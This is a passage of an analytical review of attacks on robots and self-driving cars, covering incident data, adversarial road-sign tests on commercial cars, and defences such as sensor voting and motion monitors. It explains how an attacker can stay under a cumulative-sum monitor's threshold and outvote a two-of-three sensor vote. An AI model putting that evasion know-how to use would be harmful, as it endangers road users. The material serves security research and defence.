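The abstract gives no hospital, country, manufacturer, number of victims or reference. The body of the review does not mention the event, even where it discusses medical robots. The introduction says that cyber-attacks on robots have caused injuries and deaths, but it cites a 2021 paper on the internet of things, which cannot be the source for a 2022 event. The conclusion illustrates the danger with NotPetya and Triton, two pieces of malware unrelated to medical robots.

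Police and medical regulators would normally investigate patient deaths caused by a hacked machine, and there would be names and dates. The claim that such deaths occurred includes no such details, so it is not evidence, and there is no basis for reporting it as an incident.

The review's figures on recent attacks have a similar problem. It lists nine "cyber-physical attacks" from 2019 to 2022, seven of them spoofing and two denial of service, and concludes that attacks are increasing. The references behind the list are research papers, including a survey of sensor spoofing by Xu and colleagues and several proposals for detecting spoofing. The list therefore shows what researchers were writing about, not how often attacks occurred.

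### What incident databases count

Public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, but they were not designed to count attacks. The AI Incident Database files the three Ecovacs takeovers together as Incident 842. Its entity page for Baidu lists the Wuhan stoppage as Incident 1460 and describes it as a reported system failure. Counting robot entries without reading them would therefore mix attacks with system failures.

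The number of press reports attached to an entry is also a poor measure of an incident's size. The database links 16 reports to the hacked vacuums but only three to the stoppage in Wuhan, which involved at least 100 cars.

The OECD's incident monitor relies partly on AI-generated summaries of news articles. One entry dates the slur-shouting vacuum to 20 January 2025, eight months after the event, and mentions only one victim. Another, *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024), appears to class ABC's test as a privacy violation, even though the owner had given permission. A careless reader could count one story as two incidents, one with the wrong date and one with a target who had consented.

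Some cases are hard to classify even with all the facts. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* reports that Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to roughly 7,000 strangers' DJI vacuums while trying to steer his own, and that DJI fixed the problem in February 2026. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that in October 2026 *The Verge* found he could also access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eiliko robots. The owners had not agreed to the access in either case, but he reported what he found and did not use it against them. These cases are closer to vulnerabilities than to incidents, and counting every exposed robot as a victim would obscure the few known hostile takeovers.

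### Rare or unreported?

Surveys might reveal incidents that never reach the press. The two surveys in *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* gave figures of 9% for ROS users and 27% for PX4 users, but they had only 52 and 11 respondents, respectively.

Even if these samples had been random, the true share could plausibly lie between 4% and 21% for ROS and between 10% and 57% for PX4. The respondents were volunteers who had seen an announcement on a community forum. Universities were the largest source of ROS respondents, at 30%, and people who work on security may have been more likely to answer.

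In a PX4 forum post, the review's author presented both percentages as shares of people who had seen an attack. The PX4 question was not limited to attacks, so its percentage should not be used that way. The ROS figure is weak evidence that attacks occurred in 2019, and it may include demonstrations by colleagues.

Other answers provide better evidence about under-reporting. About half of the ROS users had identified weaknesses in their robots, but only 26% used security assessments or audits, and only 36% had protective measures on the robots themselves. Organisations that rarely check will miss most quiet intrusions. The unidentified client that stayed connected to the Hookii lawnmower server for 49 days was discovered only because outside researchers looked at the records.

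The number of known incidents depends on how many people notice and how many of those tell anyone:

known incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share made public

The small number of published cases is poor evidence of how often strangers spy on homes through robot vacuums. If strangers secretly watched 100 homes, one owner in ten noticed, and three in ten of those talked to a journalist, the public would hear of three cases. The public would also hear of three cases if there were only three intrusions, but every intruder shouted through the speaker and every owner complained publicly. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Published cases may be an equally poor guide to attacks on factories, since a company that loses production to an intruder has little reason to announce it.

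Attacks that stop or crash a robotaxi are much harder to hide, because passengers film them, other drivers complain, and the operator records each car's movements. Waymo linked 30 eggings to one man within about three months. Remote takeovers of robotaxis are therefore probably rare in reality as well as in the press.

It also makes sense that attackers rarely use adversarial examples, which take more skill than simpler methods and may fail in use. The man in Denver needed a few cones and some eggs, and the people who harassed the Ecovacs owners probably needed only leaked passwords and a flaw that researchers had already described in public. NIST's two cases from outside robotics fit this pattern, since the attackers mostly used simple tricks.

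A criminal use of an adversarial example against a car might also go unrecognised. If a car ran a stop sign, investigators would first suspect an ordinary perception error. They could examine any stickers left on the sign, but a projected lane line or a burst of laser pulses would leave nothing at the scene, and only the car's sensor recordings could show what had happened.

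## Why attacks that work in papers often fail on commercial products

Researchers usually test adversarial road signs on models they downloaded or trained themselves. A commercial car runs software they cannot inspect, and that software does more than detect signs in single images. Tests on such cars are rare, but in the largest one, most of the published attacks had no effect.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

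For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling brands in the US and tested them. They presented the results at a security conference in February 2025. To protect the makers, they listed five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, and did not say which one they had not tested.

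The team tested three hiding attacks that use stickers: one by Eykholt and colleagues, one by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and others. Nobody had published the code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the researchers who created them. On the original models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the published ones, or better.

The team designed three attacks for both a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, using YOLO v5 for one version of each and Faster R-CNN for another. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs and one recognized both, so there were five recognition functions to attack. Three attacks, each designed on two models, gave 30 combinations across the five functions.

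A driver then drove each car past the sign three times per combination, at 5 mph (8 km/h) on an empty car-park roof on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from the same car all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. Jia's attack had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled a commercial car in its original test, but it failed on all four cars here.

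The two averages measure slightly different things, because the original results are based on video frames and the retest results on complete drives. Three runs are also too few to rule out that some of the 28 combinations might work occasionally, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes sales of the fifth brand, which they did not test, and assumes that all cars of a brand recognize signs the same way.

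The vulnerable car is harder to explain than the resistant ones. The two attacks that always fooled it had published transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%, so its stop-sign recognition was apparently weaker than the research models'. The team could not find out why and informed the manufacturer.

### Cars that remember signs

In a separate experiment, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

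To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it, whereas making a false sign appear requires only one success. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average success rate is 50%, but a hiding attack with this pattern would never work on the car, while an appearing attack always would.

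If the moments are independent, the chances are:

hiding succeeds = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

false sign appears = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

Here h₁ is the chance of hiding the sign at the first moment, a₁ is the chance of making a false sign appear at that moment, and so on. The number of moments, m, depends on how fast the car is moving:

m = detection distance ÷ (speed × time needed to store a sign)

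With 20 moments, an attack that has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of hiding it at all 20. An appearing attack with only a 10% chance of working at each moment has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of working at least once.

The rooftop test was close to the twenty-moment case. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so it has about 22 chances to store the sign if storing takes one second. At 35 mph it has only about three, and the same 90% attack would succeed 73% of the time. Hiding the sign was therefore harder in the slow test than it would be in normal traffic.

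The moments are not independent. Consecutive images of one sign share the same light, the same print and nearly the same angle, so stickers that fool the detector at one moment will probably fool it at the next. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, hiding would work 90% of the time and appearing 10%. If they did so in four groups of five, the figures would be 66% and 34%. The formulas therefore probably exaggerate the size of memory's effect, but the direction is correct.

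Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the formulas to new measurements of the old stop-sign attacks, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. The last two columns of the table show the results for the models each attack was designed on.

| Attack | Published transfer rate | Successful runs on commercial cars | Average success per frame | Calculated success with memory |
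|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 3 of 30 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 3 of 30 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and others | 89.8% | 0 of 30 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction describes this as a drop from roughly 50–90% to at most 6.6%. That is true of two attacks, but Zhao's attack kept about half of its success rate. On six other research models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% with memory.

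These calculated rates describe what the car displays, which is not always what matters for driving. Eykholt's stickers were least effective in the last 10 metres, where they hid the sign in 10% to 42% of frames. At 25 mph, a car needs about 10 metres to stop even when braking hard. If the car first detected the sign within that distance, the attack would count as a failure, although the car would probably cross the stop line.

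Memory also cannot fully explain the 28 failures. The one car that showed no memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember signs. In many of the combinations, the stickers may not have misled the car's detector.

### False signs are easier

The formulas reverse the ranking of Zhao's two attacks. Per frame, hiding a stop sign worked about three times as often as making one appear. With memory included, the calculated success rate on the model the attacker knows is 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for making one appear. On other models, it is 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

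A later test on commercial cars fits this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like street art or a logo but are read by a detector as a road sign. They drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times per scenario, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took the posters for real signs.

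This is level 3 evidence for a false display. An experimenter watched the screens from the back seat, and the paper does not report that either car braked.

Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for those of three older attacks. It recognized an older pattern only from about 15 metres away, too late to affect its decision. Recognizing a false sign once is thus enough to put it on the dashboard, but the recognition has to come early enough to change how the car drives.

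### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, had already tested whether hiding a stop sign from a car's detector makes the car drive through it. They filmed printed signs from a car's position in its lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then supplied detections at those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from openpilot, and ran it ten times at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph.

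The three original attacks, also used in the later retest, never made the car cross the stop line at speeds where it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, even though the most effective one had an average model-level success rate of 71.2%.

The stickers accounted for only about 5 percentage points of even that rate. The detector, YOLO v2, missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, averaged over the same distances, and never found it beyond 20 metres.

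The other attacks failed mainly because they worked best at the wrong distances. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. At 15 to 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign with Zhao's stickers in 90.4% of frames. A tracker with Apollo's settings starts to track an object after four detections in a row, which at that rate happens on about two out of three attempts. The car was therefore tracking the sign before it had to brake.

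Wang and Luo's team then designed attacks for the whole system, with two changes:

- They matched the sign sizes used in the design to those a moving camera records. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records many frames of a small sign and few of a large one. A width of 50 pixels occurs four times as often as one of 100 pixels. Earlier designers had treated all sizes as equally common.
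- They ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop in time, or at which the detector could not find even an unaltered sign.

With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average, up from none. Matching the sizes alone raised the rate to 20%, and restricting the distances alone raised it to 28%. At the distances that mattered for braking, average model-level success rose from about 31% to 69%. Results still varied widely. Against YOLO v5, the new attack caused a violation in every trial at 35 mph but in only one of ten at 25 mph.

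The zero result for the older attacks also depends on how hard the car brakes. In further tests at 35 mph, Jia's original attack never worked when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, but it caused violations in up to half the runs when the car braked at 3.4. The gentler braking takes 36 metres instead of 20, so the car has to recognize the stop sign from farther away, where the sign is easier to hide. A robotaxi that relies on its camera to find stop signs could therefore be more vulnerable if it brakes gently for its passengers' comfort than if it brakes late and hard.

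The zero does not apply to other objects either. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs in its original form and in 82% after a redesign. All these results are level 1, and the attackers knew the detector they were attacking.

### Why the papers gave higher numbers

To test an attack on a moving car, a researcher needs a car, a place to drive it and people to keep others safe. Shen and colleagues put the price of a test vehicle at about $250,000. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test that required closed roads in an industrial park, special permission and three people. One operated the car, another had a remote emergency brake and the third handled the attack equipment.

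Most researchers test attacks on recorded images, which is much cheaper than testing the whole system. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the evaluations tested effects on the whole system. For camera object detection, the most studied component, only 7.4% did. Cost is probably not the only reason whole-system tests are rare for cars. Every attack paper in a comparable survey of drone security had tested the whole system, though a crashed drone is also cheaper than a crashed car.

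The more recent survey by Khan and colleagues found that only 15 of the 48 papers it reviewed included real-world tests, and even fewer tested in varied weather and light. Many of the papers without real-world tests relied on a few datasets of recordings, such as KITTI.

Khan and colleagues had the same difficulty themselves. They propose an attack that combines an infrared laser with false LiDAR points to fake a pedestrian. To test it, they pasted pictures of pedestrians and clusters of points into KITTI recordings. Their simulation left out the filters that block most infrared light in car cameras, and they do not claim the attack would work on a road.

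Many tests are also open-loop, meaning the model's output does not affect its next input. Suppose a pattern on the road makes a model steer slightly to the left. In a test on recorded video, the next image still shows the view from the middle of the lane, so the error never grows or shrinks. In a closed-loop test, the car moves left, its camera films the lane from a new angle, and the software may correct the error or let the car drift further. Open-loop results can therefore overstate or understate an attack's effect.

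Shen's group ran stop-sign attacks in a closed-loop simulator under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light, and the model-level and system-level results often contradicted each other. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a newer test platform that can also connect a simulated scene to a real vehicle. This might make closed-loop tests easier for groups without a test track.

Published success rates are also higher because many attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker is assumed to know the model's internals. Two-thirds of the attacks in the 2022 survey were white-box, and only 9.3% were black-box. A white-box pattern may exploit quirks of a single model. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, Zhao's appearing attack fooled YOLO v3, the model it was designed against, in 98.6% of digital test images. Its success rate on seven other detectors ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%.

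Robotaxis are the largest gap in the evidence. Neither the retest nor the tests by Ma and colleagues included one. The retest used ordinary cars with driver assistance, and the handbooks for the brands tested mention only a camera as the source of sign information. A robotaxi may also have a stored map that marks stop signs, so hiding a sign would matter less. A map would be less help against a false temporary speed limit, because real temporary limits are often missing from maps too. Researchers can buy or rent a car with driver assistance, but they can't normally run their own tests on a robotaxi.

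Sign memory may also matter less in newer driving software, because an end-to-end model need not keep a separate list of signs. The two formulas may therefore not apply to it. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack that steers such models with a changing pattern. The researchers designed the pattern on one group of models and tested it on two others along four routes, where its main success rate was between 79% and 100%. The pattern also worked on a physical test vehicle in two environments when shown on a phone screen. This is level 2 evidence, and nobody has shown the same on a commercial car.

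### What an attacker can still do

The 28 failures out of 30 don't show that the cars are safe from such attacks, because the 6.67% success rate is an average over patterns that nobody had adapted to the cars. An attacker who wants to fool one particular model can rent it, try several patterns in an empty car park and keep the one that works. For the vulnerable car, two of the six stop-sign patterns worked every time. The average better predicts how often an attack will work when the attacker puts up stickers without testing them first, or wants to fool every car that passes.

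Attackers can also redesign their attacks. The three attacks in the retest date from 2018 to 2022, before anyone had published the discovery of sign memory. The whole-system design by Wang, Luo and colleagues and the posters by Ma's team succeeded where older attacks had failed, although nobody has yet tested the whole-system design on a commercial car.

An attacker could also cover a stop sign with a bag, and the laser that hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR at 60 km/h did not depend on road signs. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports an attack on LiDAR localization that had much the same effect on KITTI recordings, in Autoware and in a physical test, with three different LiDARs. The paper warns manufacturers not to rely on simulation alone. None of those tests used a commercial car either, so the attack might still fail on one, but a car's resistance to stickers is no evidence that it would fail.

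## Technical defences and what limits their use

Carmakers probably added sign memory to cope with signs briefly hidden by passing lorries, but it also blocks many sticker attacks. A defence built for security is harder to design because it must detect attacks made to evade it without reacting to the millions of camera frames that contain no attack.

### Comparing one sensor with another

A cross-sensor check looks for objects that appear in one sensor's data but not in another's, such as a false car that a laser attack adds to the LiDAR data but not to the camera image.

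A simple version of this check can be dangerous, according to *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirrors that create phantom objects in LiDAR data. In poor light, a camera often misses a real obstacle that the LiDAR registers clearly, and a rule that discards every unconfirmed object would delete it. The researchers also tried a thermal camera, which shows only the background temperature where a phantom appears to stand. This could help confirm a pedestrian, but a real concrete block can also be at background temperature.

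With only two sensors, a disagreement also doesn't reveal which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that camera-radar fusion was very sensitive to attacks on the camera and much less so to the radar attacks tested. It suggests estimating each sensor's reliability and using earlier frames to help settle disagreements, but it does not test this defence and leaves its delay and computing cost to future work.

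In their April 2026 survey of 48 papers, Khan and colleagues found few defences for sensor fusion, but their figures are inconsistent. They report that about 75% of the papers propose no defence or only a narrow one, and that 16 papers (33%) introduce defences designed for multi-sensor threats. That would leave 67% in the first group.

The 16 probably comes from the last column of the survey's main table, which has about 16 ticks. That column marks papers that recommend fusion as a defence, often without testing it, so probably far fewer than 16 tested it. The sample is also mainly attack papers, which makes it a poor measure of defence research as a whole. In a broader review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues counted 33 on defences specific to autonomous systems.

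### Mobileye's two-of-three vote

A third sensor can settle a disagreement between two others. In the design that Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, present for Mobileye, the camera, radar and LiDAR systems each decide whether the car should brake hard, and the car follows the majority. If each system is wrong with probability ε and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with this probability:

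3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

With ε at one in 1,000, the result is about three in a million.

A majority vote needs a yes-or-no question, because three systems that estimate where the lane runs may give three different answers. Mobileye therefore generalizes the vote with a design called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Primary system proposes a lane or path, and the Guardian checks whether the proposal is valid. The car uses the proposal if it is valid and the Fallback system's proposal if it is not.

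For braking, this gives the same result as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the Primary, the radar the Guardian and the LiDAR the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the LiDAR, whose answer must match one of the other two. It takes faults in any two of the systems to cause a wrong decision.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases its safety argument on a majority of systems whose errors are approximately independent. This assumption also reduces the amount of testing needed, as a worked example from BMW shows. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) considers three sensors that miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Since no misses in 1,000 encounters does not prove that a sensor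 is perfect, it sets their failure probabilities at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the errors are independent and the car brakes when at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, it fails to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, or 100 times as much data.

An attacker can choose which sensors fail together. The table assumes that each sensor is normally wrong once in 1,000 cases and that a deceived sensor always gives the answer the attacker wants.

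| Sensors deceived | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0003% |
| One | 0.2% |
| Two | 100% |

If an attacker deceives one of the three sensors, the majority vote is still correct almost every time, but an ordinary error in either of the other two is enough to defeat it. An attacker who deceives two sensors can outvote the third even when it is correct. The altered traffic cone, which both camera and LiDAR models missed, is an example of an attack on two sensors at once.

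*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a simulated attack that adds a matching false object to both the camera and LiDAR data. The attack succeeded in 85.5% of attempts, with an average confidence of 0.75 for false vehicles and 0.56 for false pedestrians. Khan and colleagues' simulation of the same idea produced a false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, while a real car in the scene scored 0.43.

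Both tests used PointPillars, a detection model that Khan and colleagues elsewhere list as LiDAR-only. Unless the researchers added a camera input, the false LiDAR points alone may have caused the detections. The results are level 1 evidence, and neither test included a three-sensor vote.

Voting also doesn't help a car interpret road signs, because radar and LiDAR cannot normally read them. Mobileye can instead use the mapped record of other drivers' behaviour that Ismail describes, so an attacker would have to deceive earlier drivers as well as the car.

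Maps of past traffic and the behaviour of other drivers can mislead a car that uses them to check road signs. A real temporary speed limit may be too new to appear on the map, and drivers may ignore it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz point out that most drivers slow down at stop signs without stopping completely, so a car that trusted other drivers too much could learn to discount real signs. A map of past traffic also cannot reveal a pedestrian whom an attacker has just hidden from the sensors.

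### Fingerprinted laser pulses

At least one commercial LiDAR, Hesai's Pandar128, checks the gap between paired pulses, according to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*. Attackers can defeat this check with rapid pulses that match the gap by chance.

The prototype chip in that paper also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. Suppose the LiDAR sends two pulses 300 nanoseconds apart with strengths in the ratio 5 to 3. A target such as a dark coat weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio stays the same unless the receiver is overloaded. The LiDAR accepts an echo only if both the gap and the ratio are close enough to the expected values. An attacker who matches the gap by chance will usually have the wrong ratio.

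The chip's reported 73% protection came from an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away. The researchers scanned the scene twice under attack, at two laser strengths, and applied the strength check afterwards on a computer, so the chip has not yet rejected false pulses in real time. The researchers also tested only one attack, and an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would copy both the ratio and the gap.

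The prototype's range was a greater limitation than its power consumption, which does not seem to be the obstacle. It reliably detected dark targets only up to 50 metres away, which the researchers attribute to the optics. A car at 120 km/h needs about 80 metres to brake. The receiver circuit used 3.1 milliwatts per channel, against 7.2 for the most efficient earlier design in the comparison, because it measures a pulse's strength only around its peak.

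Software cannot recover a jammed scene from the finished LiDAR points, so *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* uses the full light signal from which the LiDAR calculates those points. LiDAR that sends a continuous wave of changing frequency is naturally less sensitive to light from other sources, but its cost has limited its use in cars.

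### Comparing motion with a physical model

A motion monitor predicts a robot's next position from its last position, speed and commands, and raises an alarm if a sensor reading differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold. It catches sudden jumps, but an attacker can still move the position estimate a long way by keeping the difference just below the threshold, as in the earlier example of a drifting GNSS position.

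A stricter monitor adds up the differences:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + difference − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 metres and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 5 metres. An attacker who keeps the false position 2.5 metres from each prediction adds 2 metres to the sum per step and triggers the alarm at the third step. But an attacker who knows the settings can keep the false position 0.5 metres from each prediction, so the sum never rises above 0. If the filter gives each reading a weight of 0.2, the estimate still moves by 0.1 metres per step and is 10 metres wrong after 100 steps.

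Without the monitor, reaching the same error took 20 steps, so the monitor slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. The delay still helps because it leaves more time for a landmark or another sensor to correct the error. A smaller allowance would slow the attack further, but ordinary satellite errors between tall buildings would then cause frequent alarms.

Bulusu describes attackers who shape false signals to look like the robot's expected noise, which makes the signals hard for any statistical monitor to detect.

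SpecGuard, a defence for drones that detects false sensor data and tries to complete the mission safely, is one of the few defences whose overhead has been measured. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report a 92% recovery rate and a 15% performance overhead. If a control cycle allows 2.5 milliseconds and the normal calculation takes 2, the overhead raises that to 2.3, which still fits. On a computer that already needs 2.3 milliseconds, it would raise the time to about 2.65, and the drone would miss its deadline.

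### Hardened and certified perception models

Developers can harden a perception model by adding adversarial examples to its training data. This adds little or no delay while the robot is running, but the training requires a lot of computation and protects poorly against new kinds of attack. Developers can also resize, crop or smooth each image before the model processes it. This requires little computation, but attackers who know about the step can often design a pattern that still fools the model.

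A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. PatchCleanser, for example, masks different parts of an image in turn and compares the model's answers. If the masks are large enough, at least one hides the whole printed patch from the model. When the answers disagree, PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to decide which answer to trust.

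According to Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, the guarantee applies to patterns that cover up to 2% of the image. In a photograph of a whole street, 2% is larger than most distant road signs. But many sign classifiers receive an image cropped to the sign, and the stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO v3 covered 20% to 25% of the sign. PatchCleanser was also evaluated on ImageNet and CIFAR, collections of ordinary labelled pictures, so those results do not show that a moving car would find a sign in time.

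The masks also take computing time. If 36 masks are needed and the model takes 10 milliseconds per image, the first round alone takes 360 milliseconds when the masked images are processed one at a time. A camera recording 10 frames a second leaves only 100 milliseconds per frame. Processing the masked images in parallel would reduce the delay but require a more powerful computer.

A different approach, called Time-Travel, compares the current view of a sign with older images of the same place. It detected all the adversarial signs in its evaluation. The method should work well for permanent signs, but a new sign has no older images.

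Lopez Pellicer and colleagues scored 30 defences on speed, adaptability, interpretability and use of computing resources, and found few close to ready for use. The individual scores should be treated with caution because they reflect expert judgement of published results, not new tests. PatchCleanser, a certified defence, received 4.5 out of 5, which requires nearly full marks on all four criteria, yet they rate certified defences in general as only moderate on speed and low on adaptability. No carmaker is publicly known to use a certified model to recognise road signs.

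### Authenticated messages in ROS 2

When ROS 2's security features are switched on, a motor controller can reject an intruder's false speed commands. Under the rules Hussain and colleagues wrote for attacks on robots, sending false content requires an unauthenticated channel, so authentication blocks the attack. Authentication does not block flooding, which under the same rules requires only that the attacker can transmit on the channel.

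Even if a robot rejects every false message, an attacker can send so many that genuine ones arrive late. One example, a satellite that docks automatically, includes limits on the message rate and isolation of the radio link as separate protections. Signatures also don't prevent eavesdropping, because they prove who sent a message but don't conceal its content.

Authentication can show where a message came from but not whether its contents are true. If a laser puts a false wall into a LiDAR's data, the LiDAR's software still signs that data with a valid key. The data then pass the authentication check, which gives the planner no basis for rejecting them.

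Makers do not always switch these features on, and Ghost Robotics left them off on the Vision 60. Someone also has to replace keys and permissions when the software changes, which is manageable for one research robot but harder for a fleet of thousands running several software versions.

### Independent safety controllers

An independent safety controller checks the main software's plans, or takes over if the main software fails. It can stop a dangerous command whatever caused it, including a misread sign or an intruder. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) reports that Waymo and General Motors had described independent collision-avoidance systems in their safety reports. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) announced two completely separate self-driving systems for the same car.

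*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design in which several AI models analyse the surroundings and a voter removes outputs that differ too much from the others. A separate path without AI serves as a fallback. Against an attacker, the fallback is probably more useful than the voter, because a pattern that fools one camera model often fools others trained for the same task, and the voter would then remove the correct output.

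*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a car with several channels, each of which proposes a trajectory and has its own account of the surroundings. The car tests every trajectory against every account, so three channels require nine tests. If the current channel is dangerous and another is safe, the car switches to the safe one. If no channel is safe, the car waits until close to the last moment at which it can still avoid the danger before starting an emergency manoeuvre, so that a brief false alarm has time to disappear.

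A separate safety controller fails if it depends on the same false data as the main software. Even with its own computer and program, it can't protect a pedestrian whom an attack has hidden from the LiDAR that both systems use. The controller's usual last resort is to stop the car, so an attacker who wants to block a street may only need to trigger that response.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 100,000 frames. At 10 frames a second, it checks 36,000 frames an hour, so each car has 0.36 false alarms an hour, or about one every 2.8 hours. A fleet of 2,000 cars driving 10 hours a day would have 7,200 false alarms a day.

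If the cars braked hard at each alarm, passengers could be hurt and drivers behind might crash into the cars. If the fleet also suffered one real attack a day, only one alarm in about 7,200 would be genuine. An operator could reasonably refuse such a detector because it would cause more danger than the attacks it was meant to stop. To limit false alarms to one a day, the detector could make only one error in 720 million frames.

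Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one every two weeks across the fleet if errors in successive frames were independent. But low sun or a dirty lens affects many frames in succession, so the real improvement would be much smaller. The requirement would also add a delay of a tenth of a second, during which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres.

A car can also respond more gently, for example by slowing down or giving the suspect sensor less weight. This makes false alarms tolerable, but it may not be enough if the LiDAR has stopped detecting a pedestrian 30 metres ahead.

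Published accuracy figures rarely show whether a detector is usable. Solanki and colleagues report that their detector of laser attacks on cameras runs in real time on a small computer with more than 90% accuracy, but that figure does not give the rate of false alarms on an ordinary road. Even if the detector were right on 99.9% of normal frames, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second.

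### What makers have disclosed

Manufacturers have published more about protection against faults than about protection against attackers. BMW has published an unusually detailed account of Personal Pilot L3, a system already in use that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In it, Werling and colleagues describe a redundant design that addresses hardware and software faults, performance limits and incomplete specifications. They warn that their examples sacrifice some realism, so their two-of-three voting calculation is not evidence of how the car combines its sensor outputs.

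| Company | What is public | What outsiders would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hesai | One LiDAR varies the gap between its pulses | It resists attackers who send rapid pulses |
| BMW | Redundancy and a statistical safety method for a released system | The redundancy holds if someone deceives two sensors |
| Mobileye | The vote, the Guardian design and the use of other cars' behaviour | The sensors still fail independently under attack |
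| Waymo | Independent collision avoidance and a check on trajectories | These checks do not rely on the same false data |

Outsiders often make such assumptions without stating them. Ismail, for example, writes that a self-driving car would still detect cross traffic and brake if someone hid a stop sign. That is plausible for a car with several sensors, but confirming it would require a test on a commercial robotaxi, and no such test has been published.

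## How robot makers repair reported flaws

Many of the software flaws researchers have found in robots have simple fixes, such as adding a password check or narrowing a server permission. Repairs have still taken from about two weeks to more than four months, and some makers have announced none.

### From private report to installed fix

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the maker privately, so that attackers don't learn of it before a software fix exists. The maker reproduces the attack, writes a fix and tests it. The researcher or the maker also requests a CVE number from an organization authorized to issue one. Ideally, the researcher publishes only after the maker releases the fix, and the owners then install it.

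Researchers normally set a deadline, because otherwise a maker could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely. Alias Robotics, the security company behind *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, allows 90 days for new flaws. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) describes 90 days as the standard period.

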